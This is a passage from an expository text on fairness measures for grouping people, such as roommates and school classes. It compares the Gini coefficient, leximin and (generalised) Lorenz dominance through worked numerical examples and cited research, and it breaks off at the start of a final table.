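
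### Units and the highest possible score

G is scale invariant: multiplying everybody's utility by the same positive number leaves it unchanged, because the gaps and the total change in proportion. Roommates can therefore rate each other out of 10 or out of 100 without affecting G, provided that all use the same scale. But (0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1) also gets the same score as (4, 5, 9, 10), although everyone is far worse off in the first. Because G does not measure the level of utility, Gini welfare multiplies average utility by 1 − G.

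If no utility is negative, G is highest when one person has all the utility. Each of the other n − 1 people then has T less than that person, so G = (n − 1)T/(n × T) = 1 − 1/n. This maximum is 0.5 for two people, 0.75 for four and 0.96 for a class of 25.

Stark finds it awkward that extreme inequality scores less than 1. In Sen's interpretation, the person at the top suffers no depression, so Stark averages over only the other n − 1 people, which multiplies G by n/(n − 1). Grouping 2 then scores 0.262 and Grouping 3 scores 0.25. Both scores grow by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

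The choice between the original and corrected formulas matters only when comparing populations of different sizes, not when comparing groupings of the same pupils. Ray (2021), in *Notes on “Notes on the Gini Coefficient(s)”*, defends the original. If one of two people has everything and an exact copy of each person is added, Ray argues, inequality should stay the same. The original score stays at 0.5, but the corrected score falls from 1 to 0.67. Ray also finds it absurd that the corrected score is the same whether one person out of two or one out of a million has everything. This reasoning seems right for a school comparing a year group of 40 with one of 200.

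### Moving the zero point

Adding the same amount to everybody's utility, however, changes the score, because the gaps stay the same but the total changes. Suppose the four roommates had used a scale that starts 10 points higher, so that A rated B at 13 instead of 3. Grouping 2 would have the profile (14, 15, 19, 20) and Grouping 3 would have (12, 20, 20, 20). Their scores would be 22/272 = 0.081 and 24/288 = 0.083, so Grouping 2 would now count as fairer. The table shows the effect of adding other amounts.

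| Added to each utility | Grouping 2: total | Grouping 2: G | Grouping 3: total | Grouping 3: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 68 | 0.081 | 72 | 0.083 |
| +4 | 44 | 0.125 | 48 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 28 | 0.196 | 32 | 0.188 |
| −6 | 4 | 1.375 | 8 | 0.75 |
| −7 | 0 | undefined | 4 | 1.5 |
| −8 | −4 | −1.375 | 0 | undefined |

The two groupings tie when the added amount is 4, and Grouping 2 is ahead when it is larger. The added amount doesn't affect leximin, which only needs the order of the utilities. Using the Gini coefficient requires knowing what a utility of 0 means, because otherwise it makes no sense to say that one person has twice as much utility as another. In an additively separable hedonic game, 0 is the utility of being alone. But questionnaire ratings from 1 to 10 don't establish that a roommate rated 1 is slightly better than an empty room.

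In the room example, everyone has one roommate, so raising all ratings by 10 raises all utilities by 10. If groups differ in size, people in larger groups gain more from the same change, so the gaps between people's utilities change too.

The lower rows of the table show a more serious problem. When some utilities are negative, G can exceed 1, and if the total is also negative, G is negative whenever people's utilities differ. With 8 subtracted, Grouping 2 scores −1.375, so a rule that picks the lowest score would choose it over a perfectly equal grouping, which scores 0. Models with enemies often produce negative utilities. The Gini coefficient is safe to use only if no utility is negative and at least one is positive.

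A grouping that leaves everyone alone violates the second condition, because all utilities are 0 and the formula gives 0/0. One could stipulate a score of 0 since everyone is equal, but any stipulated score would be very different from the scores of some profiles with almost the same utilities. With four people, the score is 0.75 if one has a positive utility and the others have 0, however tiny that utility is, and 0 if all four have it.

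### Counting benefits or counting costs

One can often describe the same outcome by what people get or by what they lack. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) shows that this choice can reverse the Gini ranking. In its setting, someone has to place a facility on a road of length 1, and people want it close by. Suppose one person lives at each end and three live in the middle.

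If the facility is at one end of the road, the five distances are 0, ½, ½, ½ and 1, and their Gini coefficient is 0.32. If it is in the middle, three people travel no distance and the other two travel ½, so the coefficient is 0.60. The end is therefore the fairer site when the coefficient is calculated from distances, even though people travel two and a half times as far in total and the longest trip is twice as long. The coefficient is higher for the middle site because its formula divides by the total distance, which is smaller there.

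Walsh therefore measures utilities, defined as 1 minus the distance. The middle site now scores 0.15 and the end site still scores 0.32, so the middle site ranks as fairer. This ranking matches common sense here, but it relies on 1 being the right number to subtract from.

The same question arises for school classes when each pupil lists three friends, because a school can count the listed friends who are in the pupil's class or those who are not. The discussion of leximin used two divisions of 25 pupils. The numbers of pupils with none, one, two and three of their friends in class were 1, 4, 10 and 10 in Division X, and 1, 6, 2 and 16 in Division Y.

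| | Sum of gaps | Friends gained | G of friends gained | Friends missed | G of friends missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Division X** | 274 | 54 | 0.2030 | 21 | 0.522 |
| **Division Y** | 294 | 58 | 0.2028 | 17 | 0.692 |

Y is slightly more equal when G is calculated from friends gained, but X is much more equal when it is calculated from friends missed. The two calculations can also give nearly opposite scores for the same grouping. If 24 pupils have all three friends and one has two, G is 0.013 for friends gained and 0.96 for friends missed. If 24 pupils have no friends and one has a single friend, the two scores are swapped.

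Permanyer and colleagues call this the consistency problem. One known remedy is the absolute Gini coefficient, which divides the sum of the gaps by n² but not by the total. It is 0.438 for X and 0.470 for Y, whether one counts friends gained or missed. It also ranks Grouping 2 (1.375) ahead of Grouping 3 (1.5) wherever the scale starts. Changing the unit alters these numbers but never the ranking. However, a gap of one friend counts the same between pupils with one and two friends as between pupils with eleven and twelve. Someone who thinks the first gap matters more has a reason to divide by the total.

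A limit on the number of friends creates a further difficulty, the boundary problem. When nearly all pupils have all three friends, there is little room for gaps, so inequality looks small for purely arithmetical reasons. Permanyer and colleagues propose dividing the measured inequality by the highest value possible with the same average. With 54 friendships to distribute, the most unequal arrangement gives 18 pupils three friends and seven pupils none, and its gaps add up to 378. Division X thus scores 274/378 = 0.72, and Division Y scores 0.90. But the class where one pupil misses one friend now scores 1, the maximum, because no arrangement with the same average is more unequal, and that seems a strange score for a school to report for an almost perfect result.

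### Why group averages are not enough

A school might prefer to compare its classes by their average utility, but the Gini coefficient of the averages can be 0 while the pupils are far from equal. Suppose two pupils in one class have utilities of 2 and 10, and two in another have 6 each. Both classes average 6, so the Gini coefficient of the averages is 0. Among the four pupils, the gaps between pairs add up to 24 and their utilities total 24, so G = 24/(4 × 24) = 0.25.

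*Within-group inequality* (Fleurbaey, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard attempt to split a Gini coefficient, such as this 0.25, into a part within groups (here, rooms) and a part between them. The between-group part is the Gini coefficient that would result if all members of a group had the group's average. The within-group part is the sum of the groups' own coefficients, each multiplied by the group's share of the people and its share of total utility. In general, the two parts do not add up to G, and the difference is a third part that reflects overlap between the groups. The table gives each part as a sum of gaps, before division by n × T.

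| Utilities in the two rooms | Within rooms | Between averages | Overlap | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping 2: (4, 5) and (9, 10) | 2 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| Grouping 3: (2, 10) and (10, 10) | 8 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| (2, 10) and (6, 6) | 8 | 0 | 16 | 24 |

In Grouping 2, both people in one room are better off than both people in the other. All four gaps between the rooms therefore run in the same direction, and the difference between the averages fully captures them. In the last row, one person in the first room is 4 below each person in the second, and the other is 4 above. These gaps cancel out in the averages but not in G, which ignores direction. Lambert and Decoster prove in *The Gini Coefficient Reveals More* that, for two groups, scaling up the incomes in the poorer group increases the overlap part, which reaches its maximum when the averages are equal. A comparison of averages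 therefore misses the most when the averages are equal.

Overlap can make a room's inequality and overall inequality move in opposite directions. Suppose two rooms of three have utilities (2, 8, 10) and (5, 5, 5), and only the first changes, to (3, 5, 12). Its average stays at 6.67, and its Gini coefficient rises from 0.267 to 0.3. Yet the coefficient for all six people falls from 0.233 to 0.214, because two people in the first room are now closer to the three at 5. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* therefore describes the Gini coefficient as not "subgroup consistent".

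The overall coefficient also cannot be calculated from each group's size, average and Gini coefficient. Creedy notes that (0, 3, 3) and (0.2, 2.6, 3.2) have the same average and the same Gini coefficient, 0.333. If a second group has utilities (3, 3, 3), the coefficient for all six people is 0.167 with the first profile and 0.18 with the second. Some other inequality measures can be calculated from each group's size, average and inequality. *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups* (Shorrocks, 1984) shows that these are exactly the measures that are a sum of within-group and between-group inequality, and transformations of such measures.

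The Gini coefficient can be split exactly into within-group and between-group parts, but only if the parts give up their usual meaning. *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient* (Heikkuri and Schief, 2026) derives such a split from a set of axioms and proves that no other split satisfies them. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (Komarova, 2026) works it out for three people, two of whom form a group. The within-group part comes from the gap between those two, and the between-group part comes from their gaps to the third person. If two roommates have 2 and 10 and someone in a single room has 6, G is 0.296, and each part contributes 0.148. Half of the inequality is therefore counted as between rooms, although both rooms average 6.

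## Groupings with the same total: when the criteria must agree and how they part

In the room example, the Gini coefficient ranks Grouping 3 above Grouping 2 only because Grouping 3 has a larger total. Comparing groupings with equal totals removes this effect, since the denominator n × T is the same for all of them and a lower Gini coefficient means a smaller sum of gaps. Utilitarian welfare ranks such groupings equally, and none of them can be a Pareto improvement on another, because a Pareto improvement raises the total.

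When utilities are counts, two groupings are quite likely to have the same total. For example, two ways of dividing a year group may put the same number of listed friends together but spread those friendships differently among the pupils.

### Lorenz dominance

Let Cₖ be the combined utility of the k worst-off people. One profile Lorenz-dominates another with the same total if its Cₖ is at least as high for every k and higher for at least one. Dividing each Cₖ by the total gives the points of the Lorenz curve, so the dominant profile's curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) compares cumulative totals in the same way to rank rules for dividing a sum among claimants.

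In Division X, from the earlier example with 25 pupils, 1 pupil gets none of their listed friends, 4 get one, 10 get two and 10 get three, for a total of 54. Suppose Division Z has the same total, but 3 pupils get none, 2 get one, 8 get two and 12 get three.

| Worst-off pupils counted | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Friends in Division X** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 39 | 54 |
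| **Friends in Division Z** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 39 | 54 |

X is never behind, including at the positions that the table omits, so X dominates Z. Both criteria must then rank X higher.

For leximin, let k be the first position at which the two sorted profiles differ. The utilities at all earlier positions are equal, so the difference in Cₖ equals the difference between the two utilities at position k. The dominating profile cannot have the lower Cₖ, so it must have the higher utility at position k, and leximin therefore prefers it.

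For the Gini coefficient, the formula for the area under the Lorenz curve gives

G = 1 + 1/n − 2(C₁ + … + Cₙ)/(n × T).

If every Cₖ is at least as high in one grouping as in another, and at least one is higher, the first grouping has a higher sum of Cₖ and a lower G. Here G is 0.203 for X and 0.239 for Z.

### Dominance as a series of transfers

Two transfers turn Z into X, and in each a pupil with three friends loses one and a pupil with none gains one. More generally, if two profiles have the same total and the same number of people, the first dominates the second exactly when a series of transfers from better-off to worse-off people, without changes of rank, turns the second into the first. Gajdos (2004), in *Single crossing Lorenz curves and inequality comparisons*, attributes this result to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's work of 1934.

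Transfers lead to dominance because each one raises Cₖ at every position from the recipient's up to the one just below the donor's, and leaves Cₖ unchanged elsewhere. Conversely, if one profile dominates another with the same total, one can construct transfers that turn the dominated profile into the target. Each step takes the lowest position that has more than its target and moves utility from it to the nearest lower position that has less than its target, stopping as soon as either position reaches its target. To get from (1, 4, 7) to (3, 3, 6), the middle person gives 1 to the worst-off, which makes (2, 3, 7), and then the best-off person gives 1 to the worst-off. Every transfer brings at least one position to its target and the last one brings two, so n − 1 transfers are always enough.

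Every criterion that satisfies anonymity and the transfer principle therefore agrees with Lorenz dominance. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) explain in *Inequality and welfare in market economies* that Atkinson reached the same ordering from welfare economics in 1970. Suppose we measure social welfare by adding up f(income) over all people, where f is increasing and strictly concave, so that each extra unit counts for less the more a person already has. One distribution of a fixed total then dominates another exactly when its sum is higher for every such f. Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett (1973) extended the result to welfare functions that are not sums in *Notes on the measurement of inequality*.

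The theorem is about lists of numbers, and the intermediate lists may not correspond to any possible grouping. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) gives an example with two indivisible items and three people. One person has both items and a utility of 10, and the others have 0. Giving each of the others the item they prefer produces utilities of 6, 6 and 0. This is an improvement in the paper's wider sense of dominance, which lets the total rise, but no deal between only two people is. A school that adjusts its classes only by steps that help one pupil and hurt one other could get stuck in the same way.

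*The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023) studies a class of problems in which each further item changes its recipient's utility by −1, 0 or a fixed amount c. It proves that every leximin allocation in these problems has the highest possible Cₖ for every k, so no allocation with the same total has a lower sum of gaps. This isn't guaranteed for groupings unless only two people's utilities are involved.

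### From two people to three

With two people and a fixed total T, the lower utility m determines the whole profile, because the other person has T − m. Leximin ranks profiles by m. The Gini coefficient is

G = (T − 2m)/(2T) = ½ − m/T,

which falls as m rises. The two criteria therefore always agree: both rank (5, 7) above (3, 9), for instance. In terms of the Lorenz curve, two people leave only one point free to move, C₁, and two curves with a single free point cannot cross.

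Leximin and the Gini coefficient can rank groupings differently even when only three people's utilities count. Suppose students A, B and C each need one of the tutors P, Q and R, and the tutors' utilities are ignored.

| Pairing | A | B | C | Total | Sum of gaps | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, BQ, CR | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 0.333 |
| AQ, BR, CP | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 0.278 |

Leximin ranks (2, 2, 8) higher because 2 is more than 1. The Gini coefficient ranks (1, 5, 6) higher.

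The two curves show the cumulative total as people are counted from the worst-off. Both start at 0 and end at 12. The curve for (2, 2, 8) passes through 2 and 4, and the curve for (1, 5, 6) passes through 1 and 6. The curve for (2, 2, 8) is higher until they cross, a third of the way from the first person to the second, and the curve for (1, 5, 6) is higher from there until they meet at 12. The area between the curves is ⅔ before the crossing and 1⅔ after it. Doubling the difference between these areas, which is 1, and dividing by n × T = 36 gives the difference of 0.056 between the two Gini coefficients.

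One can also split the change into two transfers. First A gives 1 to B, although A started with no more than B. Then C gives 2 to B.

| | Profile | Sum of gaps | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2, 8) | 12 | 0.333 |
| After A gives 1 to B | (1, 3, 8) | 14 | 0.389 |
| After C gives 2 to B | (1, 5, 6) | 10 | 0.278 |

Both transfers are between neighbours in the ranking, so each changes the sum of the gaps by twice the amount transferred. The harmful transfer at the bottom adds 2, and the equalising one above it removes 4. If C had given only 1, the result would have been (1, 4, 7). The gaps would still have added up to 12, leaving the Gini coefficient unchanged. If C had given half a point, both criteria would have ranked (2, 2, 8) higher even though the curves would still have crossed, so the criteria can disagree when the curves cross but do not have to. Leximin prefers (2, 2, 8) however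 much C gives, because A ends up with less than 2 in any case.

### The first difference or the whole area

Lorenz curves often cross in income data. In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Schwartz and Winship compared the curves of twelve countries around 1950, using figures from the economist Simon Kuznets. Of the 66 pairs of curves, 50 crossed. Dominance could rank only the remaining pairs, about a quarter of the total, and the ranking of the others could depend on the measure. For example, the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation of the logarithm of income ranked India and Sweden in opposite orders.

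When curves cross, leximin compares them from the worst-off pupil upwards and stops at the first difference, while the Gini coefficient adds up the differences along their whole length. Suppose that in one division of a class of 25, one pupil has no listed friends and the other 24 have two each. In another, three pupils have one friend, 21 have two and one has three. Both totals are 48. Leximin ranks the second division higher because nobody there is friendless. The Gini coefficient is lower, and so better, for the first, at 0.04 against 0.075. This is because the second division's cumulative total is ahead by one friend for the worst-off pupil, level for the worst-off two, and behind by one friend at each of the next 22 positions.

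The Gini coefficient gives no guarantee to the worst-off person, because a large enough reduction in gaps elsewhere can offset that person's loss. Leximin has the opposite weakness. It ranks (2, 2, 8) above (1.99, 5.005, 5.005) because the first grouping's lowest value is 0.01 points higher, even though the second has about half the Gini coefficient.

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* compares two sets of six incomes with the same total, in thousands of dollars: (4, 5, 6, 7, 14, 16) and, after sorting, (3.4, 6, 6.1, 6.5, 14, 16). The poorest person has 0.6 less in the second set, but the poorest two together have 0.4 more and the poorest three 0.5 more. The cumulative totals are equal from the fourth person on. The Gini coefficient ranks the second set as slightly more equal, 0.280 against 0.282. Leximin prefers the first set because its poorest person has more. An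 Atkinson measure based on the geometric mean also favours the first set, 0.127 against 0.132, even though it takes every income into account.

Leximin and the Gini coefficient can also disagree about a transfer that Gajdos studies, in which one person gives up some income, everybody else receives an equal share of it, and nobody changes rank. If the donor is not the worst-off person, the worst-off person gains, so leximin always ranks the result higher. The sum of the gaps between all pairs of people falls only if the donor ranks in the upper half. With utilities of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the gaps add up to 40. If the person with 8 gives 0.4 to each of the others, the sum falls to 36. It stays at 40 if the person with 6 gives instead, and rises to 44 if the person with 4 does. Gajdos observes that a decision maker who follows Rawls would accept greater inequality among the rest to help the poorest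 person.

The plain area is only one way to add up the differences between Lorenz curves. Another gives more weight to differences near the bottom. Wei (2026), in *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism*, proves which assumptions single out the plain area. The ranking must compare every pair of Lorenz curves, be continuous, never contradict dominance and not treat all curves as equal. The order of two curves must also stay the same when both are blended with the same third curve in the same proportions. This must hold whether the blending is vertical (averaging the shares that a given fraction of people hold) or horizontal (averaging the fractions of people who hold a given share). The vertical condition alone still permits extra weight at the bottom, but requiring both leaves only the plain area, and hence the Gini coefficient.

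Leximin satisfies the vertical condition, because blending two profiles with a third never changes where they first differ, but it lacks the continuity that the theorem requires. Dominance doesn't rank groupings whose curves cross, so their ranking depends heavily on the mixing conditions. Wei presents dominance as the theorem's only moral premise, but it isn't obvious why a judgement about fairness should have to satisfy the mixing conditions.

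Another approach is to strengthen dominance by degrees. *Ranking intersecting Lorenz curves* (2009) defines two sequences of criteria, in which each criterion can rank more crossing curves than the one before. In the limit, one sequence depends only on the worst-off person's share and the other only on the best-off person's.

### Different distributions with equal Gini coefficients

The Gini coefficient can give very different distributions the same score, as in the tie between (2, 2, 8) and (1, 4, 7). In *Gini index, inequality comparisons and maximim axiom*, de Mesnard (1999) considers the index invalid as it stands because of this weakness, and proposes maximin as a tie-breaker.

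The simplest case is a Lorenz curve made of two straight segments, which describes a population where all the poor have one income and all the rich have another. If the poor are a fraction p of the population and hold a share q of the total income, then G = p − q. Suppose ten people share 120 units. If four have 6 each and six have 16 each, G is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If eight have 9 each and two have 24 each, G is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Under de Mesnard's rule, the distribution in which each poor person has more is the more egalitarian, so the second ranks higher, as it does under leximin.

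*The Gini Index of an Integer Partition* (Kopitzke, 2020) examines ties in the Gini coefficient when n indivisible units are shared among n people. No ties occur for n up to 5. At n = 6, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 4) ties with (0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3), and leximin ranks the first higher because fewer people have nothing. Kopitzke also notes that when two different distributions tie, neither can dominate the other, since dominance would make one coefficient lower.

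Ties alone are a weak reason to reject the Gini coefficient. With three or more people, a fixed total leaves at least two utilities free to vary, so any continuous score gives some different profiles the same value. Leximin avoids such ties only because it is not continuous.

De Mesnard finds that the tie-breaker also cannot decide between curves with different Gini coefficients, where two "indeterminate zones" remain, and extends the analysis to curves with three segments. In the example with ten people, suppose the four poor people had 7.5 each and the six rich people 15 each. G would be 0.15, lower than the 0.2 for eight people with 9 and two with 24, but the worst-off would have 7.5 instead of 9. The tie-breaker does not apply because the Gini coefficients differ, and the criteria disagree as they did over the three students.

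## Groupings with different totals: levelling down and gains at the top

Two groupings of the same people rarely have the same total utility. A gift of money takes from one person exactly what it adds to another, but when people change roommates, the gains and losses need not be equal. Let the joint value of two people i and j be vᵢ(j) + vⱼ(i), the sum of the values they assign to each other. The total utility of a grouping is the sum of the joint values of all pairs who share a group. Moving a person breaks up some pairs and creates others, so the total changes by the joint values of the new pairs minus those of the old ones.

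In the room example, the joint values are 6 for A and B, 6 for C and D, 9 for A and C, 19 for B and D, 12 for A and D, and 20 for B and C. They add up to 72, the total when all four share one room. Each way of filling two double rooms keeps two of these six pairs, so the possible totals are 12, 28 and 32. The two school divisions that Waxman and colleagues compare have averages of 3 and 2.5 friends, so their totals would differ by 50 friendships in a year group of 100.

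The total stays fixed in the special case where all groups have the same size m and everybody agrees on how much each person is worth as company. Someone worth 5 to every companion then adds 5(m − 1) to the total in any group, so the grouping only determines who benefits. Totals vary because people disagree about one another. For example, A might be worth 3 to B, 5 to C and 10 to D.

### Equal but worse off

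The Gini coefficient ranks Grouping 1, with the profile (3, 3, 3, 3), above Grouping 2, with (4, 5, 9, 10), although everyone is worse off in Grouping 1. In a move from Grouping 2 to Grouping 1, A loses 25% of their utility, C 40%, B 67% and D 70%. The coefficient depends only on shares of the total, so it falls when the better-off lose proportionally more. Reducing inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off is called levelling down.

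The same thing can happen in a class of 25. If 24 pupils have two listed friends each and one pupil has one, G is 0.02. If all 25 have exactly one, G is 0. The second division therefore scores better on the coefficient, even though 24 pupils have one friend fewer and nobody has more. Some egalitarians reply that such a division is better in one respect but not overall, though a school that used only the coefficient would still choose it.

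Leximin never ranks groupings this way, because it satisfies strong Pareto: if everybody has at least as much utility in profile u as in profile v, and somebody has more, it ranks u above v. For any k, at least n − k + 1 people have v₍ₖ₎, the kth lowest utility in v, or more. The same people have at least that much in u, so the kth lowest utility in u cannot be below v₍ₖ₎. The sorted lists must differ somewhere because u has the larger total, and at the first difference u is higher, so leximin ranks u above v.

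*Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* (Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh, 2018) studies the problem for indivisible items. In its opening example, Alice, Bob and Carol each rent one of three cars. The table lists all six allocations in leximin order, with each person's utility for the car they get.

| Alice | Bob | Carol | Total | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skoda, 8 | Renault, 8 | Toyota, 8 | 24 | 0 |
| Toyota, 3 | Skoda, 7 | Renault, 18 | 28 | 0.357 |
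| Skoda, 8 | Toyota, 1 | Renault, 18 | 27 | 0.420 |
| Renault, 1 | Skoda, 7 | Toyota, 8 | 16 | 0.292 |
| Toyota, 3 | Renault, 8 | Skoda, 1 | 12 | 0.389 |
| Renault, 1 | Toyota, 1 | Skoda, 1 | 3 | 0 |

Everyone has a utility of 8 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, where all three drive the car they like least. Both allocations have a Gini coefficient of 0, so the coefficient ranks the worst allocation level with the best one and above the other four. (Aleksandrov and colleagues credit the allocation with a total of 28 with the highest minimum as well, but its minimum is only 3.)

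They suggest using welfare or envy to choose among the allocations that minimise inequality. That would settle the tie between the two equal allocations of cars, but it does not help when the most equal allocation is unique and bad. Suppose one person values two items at 1 and 2, and another values them at 3 and 1. Giving each the item they value at 1 produces perfect equality, while swapping the items would give them 2 and 3. Minimising the coefficient rules out the swap. It also rewards lying. If the first person reports values of ½ and 3 instead, the swap appears to give both people 3, so the rule selects it and both end up better off.

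Aleksandrov and colleagues prove that minimising the Gini coefficient can lower welfare by an arbitrarily large factor. In an example with two items, one person values them at ε and 1 − ε, and the other values them at 2 − ε and ε, where ε is a small positive number. The only allocation with a coefficient of 0 gives each person the item they value at ε. Swapping the items gives them 1 − ε and 2 − ε, which makes the minimum (1 − ε)/ε times as high and the total (3 − 2ε)/(2ε) times as high. These ratios are 99 and 149 at ε = 0.01, and they grow without limit as ε approaches 0.

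Their model divides items, which have no preferences about their owners, but the same failure can occur when people are paired with each other. Suppose A and B speak French, C and D speak English, and the four want to form two pairs for language practice. Everyone values a partner with the same native language at only ε. Each French speaker values an English-speaking partner at 1, and each English speaker values a French-speaking partner at 2.

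| Pairs | Sorted profile | Total | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language: AB, CD | (ε, ε, ε, ε) | 4ε | 0 |
| Mixed: AC, BD or AD, BC | (1, 1, 2, 2) | 6 | 0.167 |

Minimising the Gini coefficient selects the pairs in which everyone learns almost nothing. At ε = 0.01, mixed pairs would give the worst-off person 100 times as much learning and the group as a whole 150 times as much.

An organiser could discard every grouping on which another is a Pareto improvement and apply the coefficient only to the rest. This removes Grouping 1 and the same-language pairs, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose A has 5 and B has 6 in one grouping, while A has 100 and B has 5 in another. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, because moving from the first to the second would give A 95 more but B 1 less. The coefficient is 0.05 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so an organiser using it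 would choose the first, even though the worst-off person has 5 in both and the best-off person has far more in the second.

### Whose gain raises the coefficient

The Gini coefficient can get worse even if only one person's utility changes and that person gains. Stark and Kosiorowski (2025), in *A Demarcation of the Gini Coefficient*, work out exactly when this happens. Suppose the person ranked k from the bottom gains an amount δ, small enough to leave the order unchanged. The sum of the gaps, S = Σ (2i − n − 1) u₍ᵢ₎, then changes by (2k − n − 1)δ, while the total T rises by δ. The new coefficient is

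G′ = (S + (2k − n − 1)δ) / (n(T + δ)).

Since S = nTG, this is a weighted average of the old coefficient G, with weight T, and the number (2k − n − 1)/n, with weight δ. It is higher than G exactly when (2k − n − 1)/n is higher than G, which is the case when

k > (n(G + 1) + 1)/2.

The size of the gain affects how far the coefficient moves but not whether it rises or falls. In Grouping 2, the threshold is (4 × 1.196 + 1)/2 = 2.89, so a gain for either of the two worst-off people lowers the coefficient, and a gain for either of the two best-off raises it.

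| Who gains 1 | Rank | New sorted profile | Sum of gaps | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | (4, 5, 9, 10) | 22 | 0.196 |
| A | 1 | (5, 5, 9, 10) | 19 | 0.164 |
| C | 2 | (4, 6, 9, 10) | 21 | 0.181 |
| B | 3 | (4, 5, 10, 10) | 23 | 0.198 |
| D | 4 | (4, 5, 9, 11) | 25 | 0.216 |

If B valued D at 10 instead of 9, Grouping 2 would therefore get a slightly worse score, although A and C would lose nothing. Leximin ranks all four new profiles above the original one.

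Lambert and Lanza, in *The Effect on Inequality of Changing One or Two Incomes*, had already derived this threshold and interpreted it as the average rank in the population when each person is weighted by their income, or here their utility. For Grouping 2, this is (1 × 4 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 9 + 4 × 10)/28 = 81/28 ≈ 2.89. Because better-off people count for more, the threshold is never below the middle rank, and it rises with inequality. In a large population, the fraction of people below it is about (1 + G)/2. Stark and Kosiorowski apply this to Poland, where the Gini coefficient for incomes was 0.27 in 2023, and conclude that a raise for anyone in the lowest 63.5% would not have increased it.

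They also show that several people can gain at once, and even overtake one another, without raising the coefficient, as long as each ranks at or below the threshold both before and after the gains. This condition matters when many people are tied. In a class where all 25 pupils have one friend, any pupil who gains a second friend moves to the top rank, and G rises from 0 to 0.04.

Losses have the opposite effect, so the coefficient can fall when two people lose and nobody gains. If C and D each lost 1 in Grouping 2, the profile would be (4, 4, 9, 9) and G would fall from 0.196 to 0.192, because D's loss reduces inequality by more than C's loss raises it. Lambert and Lanza describe such cases with the economists' image of carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. If the donor ranks above the threshold and the recipient below it, more than 100% of the money can leak away without increasing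 inequality, so the intended recipient also loses money.

Choosing a different measure of relative inequality does not solve the problem. When the best-off person gains, everyone else who had anything has a smaller share of the total. The new Lorenz curve then lies below the old one, so any measure that agrees with Lorenz dominance shows more inequality. Measures differ only in the threshold above which a gain in someone's utility raises inequality. Lambert and Lanza calculate this threshold for several measures. For the mean logarithmic deviation, it is the average, which is 7 in Grouping 2. For the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, it is the average multiplied by one plus the square of the coefficient, or 7.9. Both thresholds, like the Gini coefficient's, fall between C's utility of 5 and B's of 9.

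### Cumulative totals without the division

One way to avoid penalising such gains is to compare the cumulative totals Cₖ without dividing them by the overall total. The generalised Lorenz curve plots Cₖ/n against k/n. Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, describe it as the Lorenz curve multiplied by the mean, so it ends at average utility instead of 100%. For the same number of people, generalised dominance compares the Cₖ as Lorenz dominance does when the totals are equal, but it also allows the totals to differ.

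| | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | C₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grouping 1** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| **Grouping 2** | 4 | 9 | 18 | 28 |
| **Grouping 3** | 2 | 12 | 22 | 32 |

Grouping 2 dominates Grouping 1. Grouping 3 starts below both of the others and ends above them, so its curve crosses theirs and dominance cannot rank it against either. Comparing generalised curves ranks no more pairs here than the Pareto test does, but it can rank more in other cases, such as two of the earlier divisions of 25 pupils. The numbers of pupils with none, one, two and three of their listed friends are 1, 6, 2 and 16 in Division Y, and 3, 2, 8 and 12 in Division Z.

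| Worst-off pupils counted | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Friends in Division Y** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 28 | 43 | 58 |
| **Friends in Division Z** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 24 | 39 | 54 |

Y is never behind Z, so it dominates Z. But Y is not a Pareto improvement on Z, because the sixth pupil from the bottom has one friend in Y and two in Z.

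The generalised curve also avoids the problems that negative utilities cause for the Gini coefficient. It is defined even when the total is zero or negative, and adding the same amount to everybody's utility never changes which profile dominates, because each Cₖ rises by k times that amount in both profiles.

Economists usually credit the main result about generalised Lorenz curves to Shorrocks. Foster and colleagues describe his 1983 article as extending the Lorenz criterion to cases where the total changes. Under this theorem, which resembles Atkinson's for a fixed total, one grouping's curve is nowhere below another's exactly when its sum of g(uᵢ) over all people is at least as high for every increasing and concave function g. Trannoy and Weymark trace the version for a fixed number of people to Tomić in 1949, and credit both Kakwani and Shorrocks with extending it to populations of different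 sizes.

If u dominates v, the sum of g(uᵢ) is at least as high for u as for v. To show this, start from v and raise the best-off person's utility until the total matches that of u. This changes only Cₙ, so u still has at least as high a Cₖ for every k. Because the totals are now equal, transfers from better-off to worse-off people, if any are needed, can turn the new profile into u. Raising the best-off person's utility cannot lower the sum because g is increasing, and the transfers cannot lower it because g is concave.

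For the converse, suppose Cₖ is lower in u than in v for some k. Let z be the kth lowest utility in v, and let g(x) be the smaller of x and z. The sum for v is then Cₖ(v) + (n − k)z, while the sum for u is at most Cₖ(u) + (n − k)z, which is less. (This g is flat above z, but adding a small enough multiple of x makes it strictly increasing without changing the verdict.)

The argument reduces every case of generalised dominance to a gain for the best-off person and transfers down the ranking, so it shows which criteria respect generalised dominance. The table shows how these two changes rate under each criterion.

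| Criterion | Gain for the best-off person | Transfer to a worse-off person |
|---|---|---|
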